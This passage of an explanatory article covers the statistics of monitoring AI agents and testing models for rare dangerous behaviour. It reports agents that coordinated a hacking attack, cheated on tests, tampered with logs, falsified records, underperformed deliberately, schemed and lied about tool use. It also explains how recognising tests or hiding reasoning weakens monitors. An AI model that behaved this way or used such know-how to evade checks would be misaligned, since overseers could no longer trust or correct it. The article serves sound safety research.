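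The items used for the check must come from the same weighted sample, because labellers make more mistakes on some cases than on others. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of machine faults, found that in a blind test of hard cases, human reviewers wrongly identified a fault in 58% of the harmless recordings. It assumes a rate of 5% to 10% for easy recordings. Sampling by score tends to select hard cases, so an unweighted error rate from that sample could badly overstate the false positives among ordinary cases.

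When violations are rare, the labeller flags few items, so experts can recheck every one. At Pinterest, when an unusual rise sets off an alert, experts recheck the positive labels that affect the estimate most. The false positives they find are typically borderline content, close to violating the policy. For such content, the measured prevalence depends partly on exactly what the policy forbids.

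## Monitoring AI systems in use for rare dangerous behaviour

Developers who monitor AI systems in use face the same shortage of true cases. They also have to deal with false flags, which accumulate over the hundreds of actions an AI agent may take in one run. Even a correct flag comes too late to prevent the harm if the agent has already sent the email or deleted the files.

### What a monitor scores and what a flag triggers

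A monitor can score a single message, a single action (such as a command that an agent runs), a whole transcript or a whole account. Scoring small units allows a quick response, but scoring larger units reveals patterns that no single step shows, such as a harmful project that a user has split into ordinary-looking requests, perhaps over several conversations.

Developers use four main kinds of proxy for harm:

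- A *guard model* is a text classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe.
- A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model that reads a transcript and rates it according to written instructions.
- A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe can therefore produce a score before the model has written anything.
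- An *unusualness detector* doesn't look for harm at all. It measures how much a conversation differs from those in its training data.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) notes that a flag can stop the output, send it to a stronger checker or call in a human reviewer. By the cost rule, each of these responses needs its own cut-off, because a needless second check does much less harm than a needless shutdown. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) suggests two cut-offs on the same score. A score above the lower one sends the action for review before it takes effect, and a score above the higher one halts the agent.

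### How much unfamiliar misbehaviour guard models catch

Feng and colleagues kept most of the types of misbehaviour they tested out of the training data, to simulate failures nobody foresaw. They also added two unusualness detectors to their guard models. One measures *perplexity*, how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the words of a new conversation. The other fits a many-dimensional bell curve to the guard model's activations on safe conversations and measures how far a new conversation's activations are from it (the *Mahalanobis distance*). The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the unusualness score.

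The table gives the average sensitivity at three false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 36.0% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 56.3% | 50.2% |

(A second table in the paper gives slightly higher figures at the 1% rate: 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 45.7% with both.)

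The unusualness detectors add between 4 and 12 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 1 or 2 at 0.5%, where a screener for rare harm needs them most.

Moving the cut-off also changes the guard model's sensitivity less than the two-curve model predicts. Two equally wide curves that matched the result at 1% would give a sensitivity of about 30% at the strictest setting and 50% at the loosest. The actual change is probably smaller because the average combines failures that the guard model usually catches with others that it almost never catches. At the 1% rate, it caught 83% of the responses that tried to control the user, 50% of the extremely flattering ones and 37% of those that showed scheming, but less than 3% of the conversations in which an assistant lied about using its tools.

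In a million transcripts of which 100 are harmful, flagging the top 2% instead of the top 0.5% would catch about 10 more harmful transcripts and add 15,000 false flags. Precision would fall from 0.7% to 0.2%.

The unusualness detectors mostly helped catch the kinds of failure that the guard model already caught in part. With both detectors, sensitivity to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) rose from 46% to 70%, and to scheming from 37% to 51%. Every combination caught less than 10% of the lies about tools and less than 2% of the insecure code. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few odd words in a false report about a tool hardly change it.

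Unusual conversations are often harmless, so these detectors can raise many false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. If 1 in 100 harmless conversations were unfamiliar in this way, the overall false-positive rate would double from 1% to about 2%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false-positive rate on Swahili to 7.6% without lowering sensitivity to misbehaviour. But a developer has to notice each new kind of harmless traffic before adding examples of it.

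Other ways of strengthening the guard model gave less consistent gains. Using the highest score from five guard models caught slightly less than using a single model, because the five models' judgments were highly correlated. Training on more kinds of misbehaviour clearly improved the detection of a few other kinds, such as scheming, but not most. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a language-model judge in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. Training a small model on 153,581 examples of known misbehaviour improved its detection mainly of similar misbehaviour.

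Yang and colleagues also tested 22 language models as judges on 3,010 examples, half of them harmless. Most judges that missed less misbehaviour raised more false alarms. We would expect this if the judges separated misbehaviour from harmless examples about equally well and differed mainly in their threshold for flagging. Yes-or-no verdicts give only one point on each judge's ROC curve, so they can't show which judge would be best at a false-positive rate of 1%.

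AI models used as judges can perform especially badly under strict cut-offs. Feng and colleagues had models rate each conversation from 0 to 100. The models occasionally gave harmless conversations extreme ratings, an example of the fat-tailed noise described earlier, so keeping false positives to 1% required an extreme cut-off. At that cut-off, the best of the six models caught 18% of misbehaviour and the other five caught none. These were fairly small models with no safety training for the task, so better judges may avoid the problem.

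### High AUC and poor timing

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether 17 monitoring set-ups flag harm at the right moment in about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents. Some transcripts contain a *decomposition attack*, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Others contain a *prompt injection*, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email.

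In each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a window that begins when the agent first commits to a harmful step and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor got credit only if its first flag fell inside the window. The next table shows three of the set-ups, all with the same language model as judge and false-positive rates of at most 10%.

| What the monitor judges | Attack | AUC | Sensitivity | First flag inside the window |
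|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the whole conversation | Decomposition | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action | Decomposition | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages quoted by another model | Decomposition | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |
| Intent of the whole conversation | Injection | 0.52 | – | – |
| The agent's latest action | Injection | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages quoted by another model | Injection | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

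The monitor that judged the whole conversation did well on decomposition attacks but barely better than chance on injections, where no cut-off kept its false positives to 10%. Telling it to judge only the agent's latest action fixed this and barely worsened its results on decomposition attacks. But even the best set-ups placed their first flag correctly in only about half of the decomposition attacks. Pramod and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same transcripts they used for scoring, and choosing them on separate transcripts lowered the timing scores for decomposition by about 12 percentage points on average.

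Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Whether this is a failure depends on what the flag triggers. Stopping an agent before it has done anything wrong disrupts honest work, but an early flag may be the most useful kind for a reviewer deciding whether to look at an account. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Those flags are false if the monitor is meant to catch misbehaving agents, but many may be correct if it is meant to catch malicious users.

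Pramod and colleagues reject F1 because it changes with the base rate, and instead report sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate. Their limit of 10% is high when harm is rare. At the running example's base rate, a monitor with 96% sensitivity would catch 96 harmful transcripts and flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so its precision (the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful) would be about 0.1%.

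Raghav's probe has the opposite timing problem, because it warns only at the last moment. In the study, one AI agent holds a secret, such as a password, that it must not share, and another agent keeps asking for it. The probe reads the first agent's activations just before each model call (a single request that produces one reply or action). On development data, its AUC was 0.96 for identifying the call that gave the secret away, 0.75 for the call before that, and 0.53 for predicting whether the agent would ever reveal the secret. A developer could use such a probe to block a leak but not to predict which runs will contain one.

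### How false flags accumulate over a run

If each harmless call has an independent chance f of a false flag, the chance that a run of n calls has at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Raghav set the probe's cut-off to flag 5% of calls in ordinary runs where nobody asked for the secret. In new runs with one of the two models tested, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%). The probe also flagged 5.5% of calls in runs where the agent never gave in. Those runs had a median of 23 calls, so at the nominal 5% rate the formula predicts at least one flag in 69% of them. The actual figure was 59%, because the flags clustered, with several in some runs and none in others.

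If a flag leads only to a quick review of one call, the per-call rate determines the workload and the clustering hardly matters. If any flag stops the agent, this cut-off would interrupt more than half of the runs in which the agent kept the secret. When the cut-off was raised until only about one such run in 20 had a flag, the share of leaking runs caught in time fell to 26%. The developer must also choose the cut-off on runs not used for training. When Raghav chose it on the training runs, it flagged 29% of new harmless runs instead of 5%.

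Requiring a text monitor to agree with the probe did not catch more leaks. At the same limit on interrupted runs, the probe alone caught 10 of the 38 leaking runs, and the best combination with a text monitor caught 9. Both monitors used the same input, and the text monitor missed most leaks at such a strict cut-off. Raghav recommends sending flagged calls to a checker with different information, such as one that can read the drafted reply before it goes out.

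About 24% of the probe's flags were correct when leaks made up 2% of the scored calls. If 1 call in 10,000 leaked and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.15% of its flags would be correct. The probe also flags permitted disclosures, which may be much more common than leaks in a real workplace.

Schirmer and colleagues avoid the accumulation problem by counting a false alarm once per run. They take n runs known to be safe and choose a cut-off that satisfies:

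(n × share of safe runs flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

This keeps the average false-alarm rate per run at or below the target, provided the safe runs resemble those in use. The "+ 1" allows for the limited sample. It also means that a target of 5% requires at least 19 safe runs, 0.1% at least 999 and 0.01% at least 9,999, with no false alarms among them. The method controls false alarms but can't improve a weak score. When Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, supplied the score, sensitivity on a set of hostile conversations levelled off below 80%.

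Systems that automatically block harmful requests need very low false-positive rates. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that check what users ask and what the model writes, and can stop a reply partway through. In 2025, Anthropic reported that these classifiers increased refusals in production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Their 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, screens all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for this version.

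In a million requests, those rates would mean about 3,800 and 500 refusals. If 100 of the requests were harmful and the newer system stopped them all, four in five of its refusals would be mistakes. That may be acceptable when the harm is severe and a mistaken refusal is only a minor inconvenience to the user. But even a low rate makes false refusals common in long agent runs. If each run made 1,000 calls, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false refusal, 39% of runs would have at least one.

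### Whether an 8% base rate is realistic

Few tests of monitors report precision, because calculating it requires an assumption about how common the harm is in actual use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors on 1,000 trajectories, half of them unethical, but calculates precision as if 8% were. Each trajectory describes someone carrying out a task step by step, such as running university admissions. The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical act and must predict whether one is coming.

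The next table derives each model's false-positive rate from the published sensitivity and precision, then uses it to recalculate precision at lower base rates.

| Model used as monitor | Sensitivity | Implied false-positive rate | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 86% | 14% | 35% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 73% | 0.8% | 89% | 9% | 0.9% |
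| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 0.4% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 0–0.6% | 100% | 10% or more | 1% or more |

GPT-5.4's perfect precision means it flagged none of the roughly 500 ethical trajectories. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At a base rate of 0.01%, about 99% of its flags would then be false. These figures are also rough, because for some of the models, the F1 scores that *PreAct-Bench* reports on balanced data imply considerably more false positives than the precision figures do.

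The 8% is the share of chatbot users' queries that earlier studies found to be malicious. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges in a footnote that this is not the rate at which models misbehave, and uses it as the closest available proxy. That rate may be reasonable for a monitor that looks for people trying to misuse a public chatbot. But how often users ask for harmful things is weak evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary work secretly pursues a harmful goal. The available evidence from deployed agents suggests a far lower rate of serious misbehaviour.

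### What it means when OpenAI's monitor finds nothing

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. A language-model judge (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) reads everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

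If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the moderate alerts amount to about 1 in 20,000 trajectories, or 0.005%. If 8% of the trajectories had contained misbehaviour this serious, the monitor would have missed more than 99.9% of it. There were about seven alerts a day, which a small team could easily review.

Such a low alert rate could mean that the monitor is excellent or that it misses many harmful transcripts. In the two-curve model, if the monitor in the running example flagged only 0.005% of harmless transcripts, it would catch about 3% of harmful ones. To catch 40% of harmful transcripts while still flagging only 0.005% of harmless ones, a monitor would need a separation of about 3.6, or an AUC of 0.995.

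What we can conclude from the zero also depends on the monitor's sensitivity. If N serious cases occurred and the monitor had an independent chance s of giving each one the top rating, the chance that none received it is (1 − s)ᴺ. The next table shows the largest N for which this chance is at least 5%.

| Sensitivity to serious cases | Largest number of cases compatible with zero alerts | Share of 20 million trajectories |
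|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 10% | 28 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1% | 298 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 1 in 6,700 |

If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of scheming at all, zero alerts put no upper limit on how often it occurred. The middle column doesn't depend on the number of trajectories, so monitoring ten times as many without an alert would lower the possible rate of serious cases but not the possible number.

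Alerts from deliberate tests show that OpenAI's monitor catches at least some staged misbehaviour. OpenAI could estimate the monitor's sensitivity by comparing these alerts with the number of tests that staff ran, although staged cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently of it, which is a useful check. If there were 30 such reports, for example, catching them all would put its sensitivity to that kind of case above about 90%. But employees would not notice successful scheming, so their reports can't show whether the monitor catches it. The monitor also relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, so its sensitivity could fall if later models reveal less in that reasoning.

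The count of zero is therefore good evidence that obvious, serious misbehaviour was very rare among these agents during those five months, but much weaker evidence about misbehaviour designed to escape notice.

### When dangerous cases come in clusters

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds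 that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

The incident doesn't contradict OpenAI's earlier zero, because these agents were taking a hacking test rather than helping staff write software. But it shows how much base rates can vary between settings. About 58% of the agents on the message board took part in the attack. If its error rates stayed the same, the monitor in the running example, with a likelihood ratio of 40, would have a precision of 98% in that group, compared with 0.4% in ordinary traffic. A developer who applied the ordinary base rate to such a group would wrongly dismiss nearly all the flags as false.

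The incident also shows that cases may not be independent. Suppose that, over the long run, 1 trajectory in 100,000 is seriously harmful. If cases are independent, 20 million trajectories should contain about 200 of them, and the chance of finding none is practically zero. But if cases come in bursts of 700, the same long-run rate gives an average of only 0.29 bursts in 20 million trajectories. The chance of no burst is then 75%, in which case even a perfect monitor would report zero cases.

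When cases are clustered, analysts should apply the rule of three to incidents instead of trajectories. Five months without an incident is compatible with a rate of up to three every five months, or about seven a year, regardless of how many trajectories the monitor has processed.

Clustering can also make an incident easier to detect. If a monitor had a 1% chance of catching each of 700 harmful runs, and its misses were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one. A reviewer who confirmed that case could then examine the other runs from the same test, where the base rate would be much higher than usual. But if the agents share a plan, the monitor may miss their runs for the same reason. In the extreme case, it catches either all of the runs or none, and its chance of detecting the incident is still only 1%.

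## Testing an AI model for rare behaviour before release

A monitor detects dangerous behaviour only once a model is in use. Before release, a developer has to decide whether to release the model as a whole, so the case being screened is the model rather than a transcript. Its score is its result on a set of tests, and it counts as harmful if it would do serious damage in use.

### Many samples of one model, but few models

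Unlike an employer, who can question a job candidate for a few hours at most, a developer can question a model millions of times, and the model starts each time with no memory of the earlier questions. This removes nearly all the random error. If a model misbehaves in 1% of a million tests, the standard error of that figure is 0.01 percentage points.

More samples don't correct a flaw in the test. If the test questions look nothing like real requests, asking a million of them will give a precise estimate of the wrong rate. The earlier formula shows how correlated errors limit the benefit of adding questions. If a single question separates harmful from harmless models by 0.5 standard deviations, and the errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.05, a thousand questions raise the separation to 2.21. Adding more questions can't raise it above 2.24.

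The other difference from screening people is that there are very few models to compare. The VA could check its suicide model against the records of millions of patients, but a developer has only a handful of earlier models similar enough to the new one. To convert scores on OpenAI's adversarial tests into expected rates of misbehaviour in use, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had to fit a line to three earlier models for each type of misbehaviour. With three points, two unrelated quantities that follow bell curves will show a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, 29% of the time.

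### A one-in-a-million behaviour

Suppose a model does something dangerous in response to 1 query in 1,000,000. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of never seeing it. In 100 million real queries, it should happen about 100 times.

If the behaviour does not appear in 10,000 tests, the rule of three implies only that its rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 30,000 cases in 100 million queries. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000,000 with the same confidence takes about three million tests in which the behaviour never appears.

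This calculation treats all queries alike, but a behaviour can be rare for two reasons. The queries that trigger it may be rare, or a common query may trigger it only occasionally, because models choose their words partly at random. A test that asks each question once will miss most cases of the second kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took one answer per request, using the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

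### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences between queries to forecast failures that testing has not yet produced. They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Because this is a continuous score, a developer can learn from queries that have never led to a failure. The forecast has four steps:

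1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the riskiest query to expect among n queries in use.

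The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* pattern, in which the share of cases above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises.

Under this assumption, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If, for example, the riskiest of 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved. The forecast is then 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries in use would therefore produce the behaviour one time in ten, even though no test query had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it.

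The fitted line also gives the share of queries above any chosen risk level and the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour. Small risks accumulate over many queries, so this chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

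For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest. The table gives the average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

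| Forecast | Error with the ten highest scores | Error with a bell curve for all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | about 50-fold | about 240-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | about 6-fold | about 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |

The errors varied widely around the 50-fold average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% when the method forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake, and the method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.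 Many of the probabilities were so small that being wrong by a large factor made little practical difference.

Those experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence. A more realistic experiment, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counted any answer that contained a key piece of dangerous information. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, though they extended only to 10,000 queries. Assuming that the highest probability in the test set would not rise gave a threefold error. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in the larger set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

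Jones and colleagues also forecast the highest probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown, across 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The forecasts were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no instructions in the test set had raised the probability above 50%.

Jones and colleagues state several assumptions that the method depends on. Test queries must come from the same distribution as real ones, but users may change their behaviour and attackers may adapt. With only ten scores, chance can affect the line, and the test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The largest deployments the researchers simulated were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, so a forecast for billions of queries would be an untested extrapolation.

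Both methods used the same data, so the large gap between them is another example of how much the choice of distribution matters at the extremes. Neither method would work for a behaviour with a separate cause, such as sabotage triggered by a phrase that appears in 1 query in a million. The ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary queries would provide no information about it.

### Estimating very small probabilities directly

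Wu and Hilton's earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), tested estimation methods on models small enough to check the answers by brute force. The models had one to four layers, and each rare event was a particular word or word fragment becoming the model's top choice after a random string of text. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type, and chose events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities using about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to work.

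One method, *importance sampling*, favours inputs that make the event more likely and weights each one to correct for the oversampling, as Pinterest does when it samples risky content more often. The other, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding any examples of the event. Its best version splits the model's internal activations on each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them across inputs, so about 65,000 inputs give 4.3 billion artificial combinations.

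Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat random sampling. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but calculating the code's probability is easy. A harmful behaviour with a secret trigger could pose the same problem, which is a reason to keep developing the less accurate method. Neither experiment is close to real use, where the worrying behaviours involve long answers or a series of actions.

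Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They altered each model to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version, and weighted the results to estimate the original model's risk. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

They also found that the risk depends heavily on wording. When another model paraphrased the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A developer who tests only one wording of each request will therefore learn little about the risk that request poses in use.

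The smallest of these estimates should be treated with caution. The main accuracy check left out requests that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't cover probabilities like 1 in 7 million. False positives from the language model that judges the answers can also inflate the estimates, as in Pinterest's measurements.

The best estimation method also depends on how serious each kind of error is. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling gives an estimate of zero when it finds no trigger, while the recombination method tends to overestimate rare events. They developed a third method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps, much as six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance combine into an event with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In two of three small models,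 this method beat recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and the third was nearly a tie. When underestimates counted as far worse, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate, so a developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer it.

### Replaying real conversations

All these forecasts need test queries that resemble real ones. Past use is the obvious source, and OpenAI has built tests from it that it called production evaluations in December 2025. Williams and colleagues describe a later version, *deployment simulation*. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for misbehaviour. After release, they use the same grader on real replies to check whether the forecast was right.

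Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Across three of the releases and 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some types of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the actual rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the previous model's rates. In their preregistered test, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the forecasts were more accurate than assuming the rates would stay the same.

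The method was more useful for predicting change, which is impossible if you assume rates will stay the same. Among types of prohibited content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's adversarial tests. The method's worst error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which may be fixable.

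Replaying past conversations is still likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Even by auditing about 700,000 real replies after GPT-5.4's release, they could rule out only new types of misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000. A behaviour just below that limit would happen nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for this, but the method works only if some past conversations could provoke the failure.

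### When a model recognises a test

Realistic tests are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. A model that recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, may behave better than it would in use, much as a job candidate might fake answers to a personality questionnaire.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI describes how metagaming grew during part of the training of its o3 model. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first reported this rise in September 2025. This part of the training was meant to improve the model's abilities. It included no alignment tests and came before safety training. The share stayed at zero on ability tests, so the model was not mentioning alignment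 tests everywhere.

Tests may be easier to recognise than a model's written reasoning suggests. Williams and colleagues gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but classified only 5.4% of real conversations that way. If a model could tell them apart equally well and misbehaved only when it thought a conversation was real, it would misbehave at least 85 times as often in use as in the tests. This is a bad case, not an estimate, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted or act on it.

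The two-curve model shows how a screen weakens when harmful models recognise its tests. Suppose a model's score is its average over many tests, and harmful models score 4 standard deviations higher than harmless ones when they recognise none of the tests. The cut-off is fixed so that it flags 1% of harmless models. If harmful models behave like harmless ones in every test they recognise, the separation shrinks in proportion to the share of tests they recognise. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 10% of all models are harmful.

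| Share of tests recognised | Separation | Sensitivity | Chance that a model that passes is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 81% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 37% | 6.6% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 9% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 1% | 10% |

The screen misses most harmful models when they recognise half the tests, and if they recognise nearly all of them, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model will recognise those too.

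According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the outside evaluator Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being evaluated as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. The trade publication Forkast says that Apollo found explicit mentions of being in an alignment test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often.

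### When developers train against the measure

Developers face the same ambiguity when they train a model to do better on a safety measure. The score may improve because the model has become safer or because it has learned to avoid what the measure detects. Similarly, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says that when models exploit loopholes to solve test tasks, their scores may no longer measure what the evaluator intended or predict what happens outside the test.

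One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a reason to falsify a log. Late in o3's capability training, the model took the misaligned action in 95.2% of samples, and its reasoning mentioned oversight or grading from outside the scenario in 54.9%. In the released model, these figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI says it is still working on ways to tell which.

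The improvement on the log test didn't extend to every kind of misbehaviour. On another test, which gives the model a reason to underperform deliberately, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period.

If models stopped reasoning in readable text, many tests would become weaker at once, as would monitors like OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues think a model's intent is generally still visible in its written reasoning, but future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent.

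### Realistic tests, untouched measures and varied evidence

One response is to make tests harder to tell from real use. In deployment simulation, the detector classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of these systems, with access to the original code and records of past responses. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had less information, the figure was only 11.6%.

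Outside researchers can't usually see private conversations, but a public collection such as WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, may be a partial substitute. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations, their average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI data.

Developers can also keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the result. These measures stay useful only if developers use them sparingly, because repeated testing can select for versions that pass even if none was trained on the test. Suppose a test catches 95% of harmful versions of a model, and the developer keeps producing new versions until one passes. If every version is harmful and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that one of the first 20 will pass.

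The third response is to combine measures that have different weaknesses. Replayed conversations show how a model behaves in ordinary use, while adversarial tests reach situations that ordinary users rarely create. Estimates from a model's activations may not require anyone to find an example of the behaviour, and monitoring after release can catch what the tests missed. Combining measures helps less if they share a weakness, for example if the graders and monitors all rely on the model's written reasoning.

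Publishing forecasts before release and checking them afterwards would also help with the shortage of comparable models. Each release adds only one model to the comparison, but it can test forecasts for many types of misbehaviour. The rarest and most serious types may produce no cases to compare with the forecasts.
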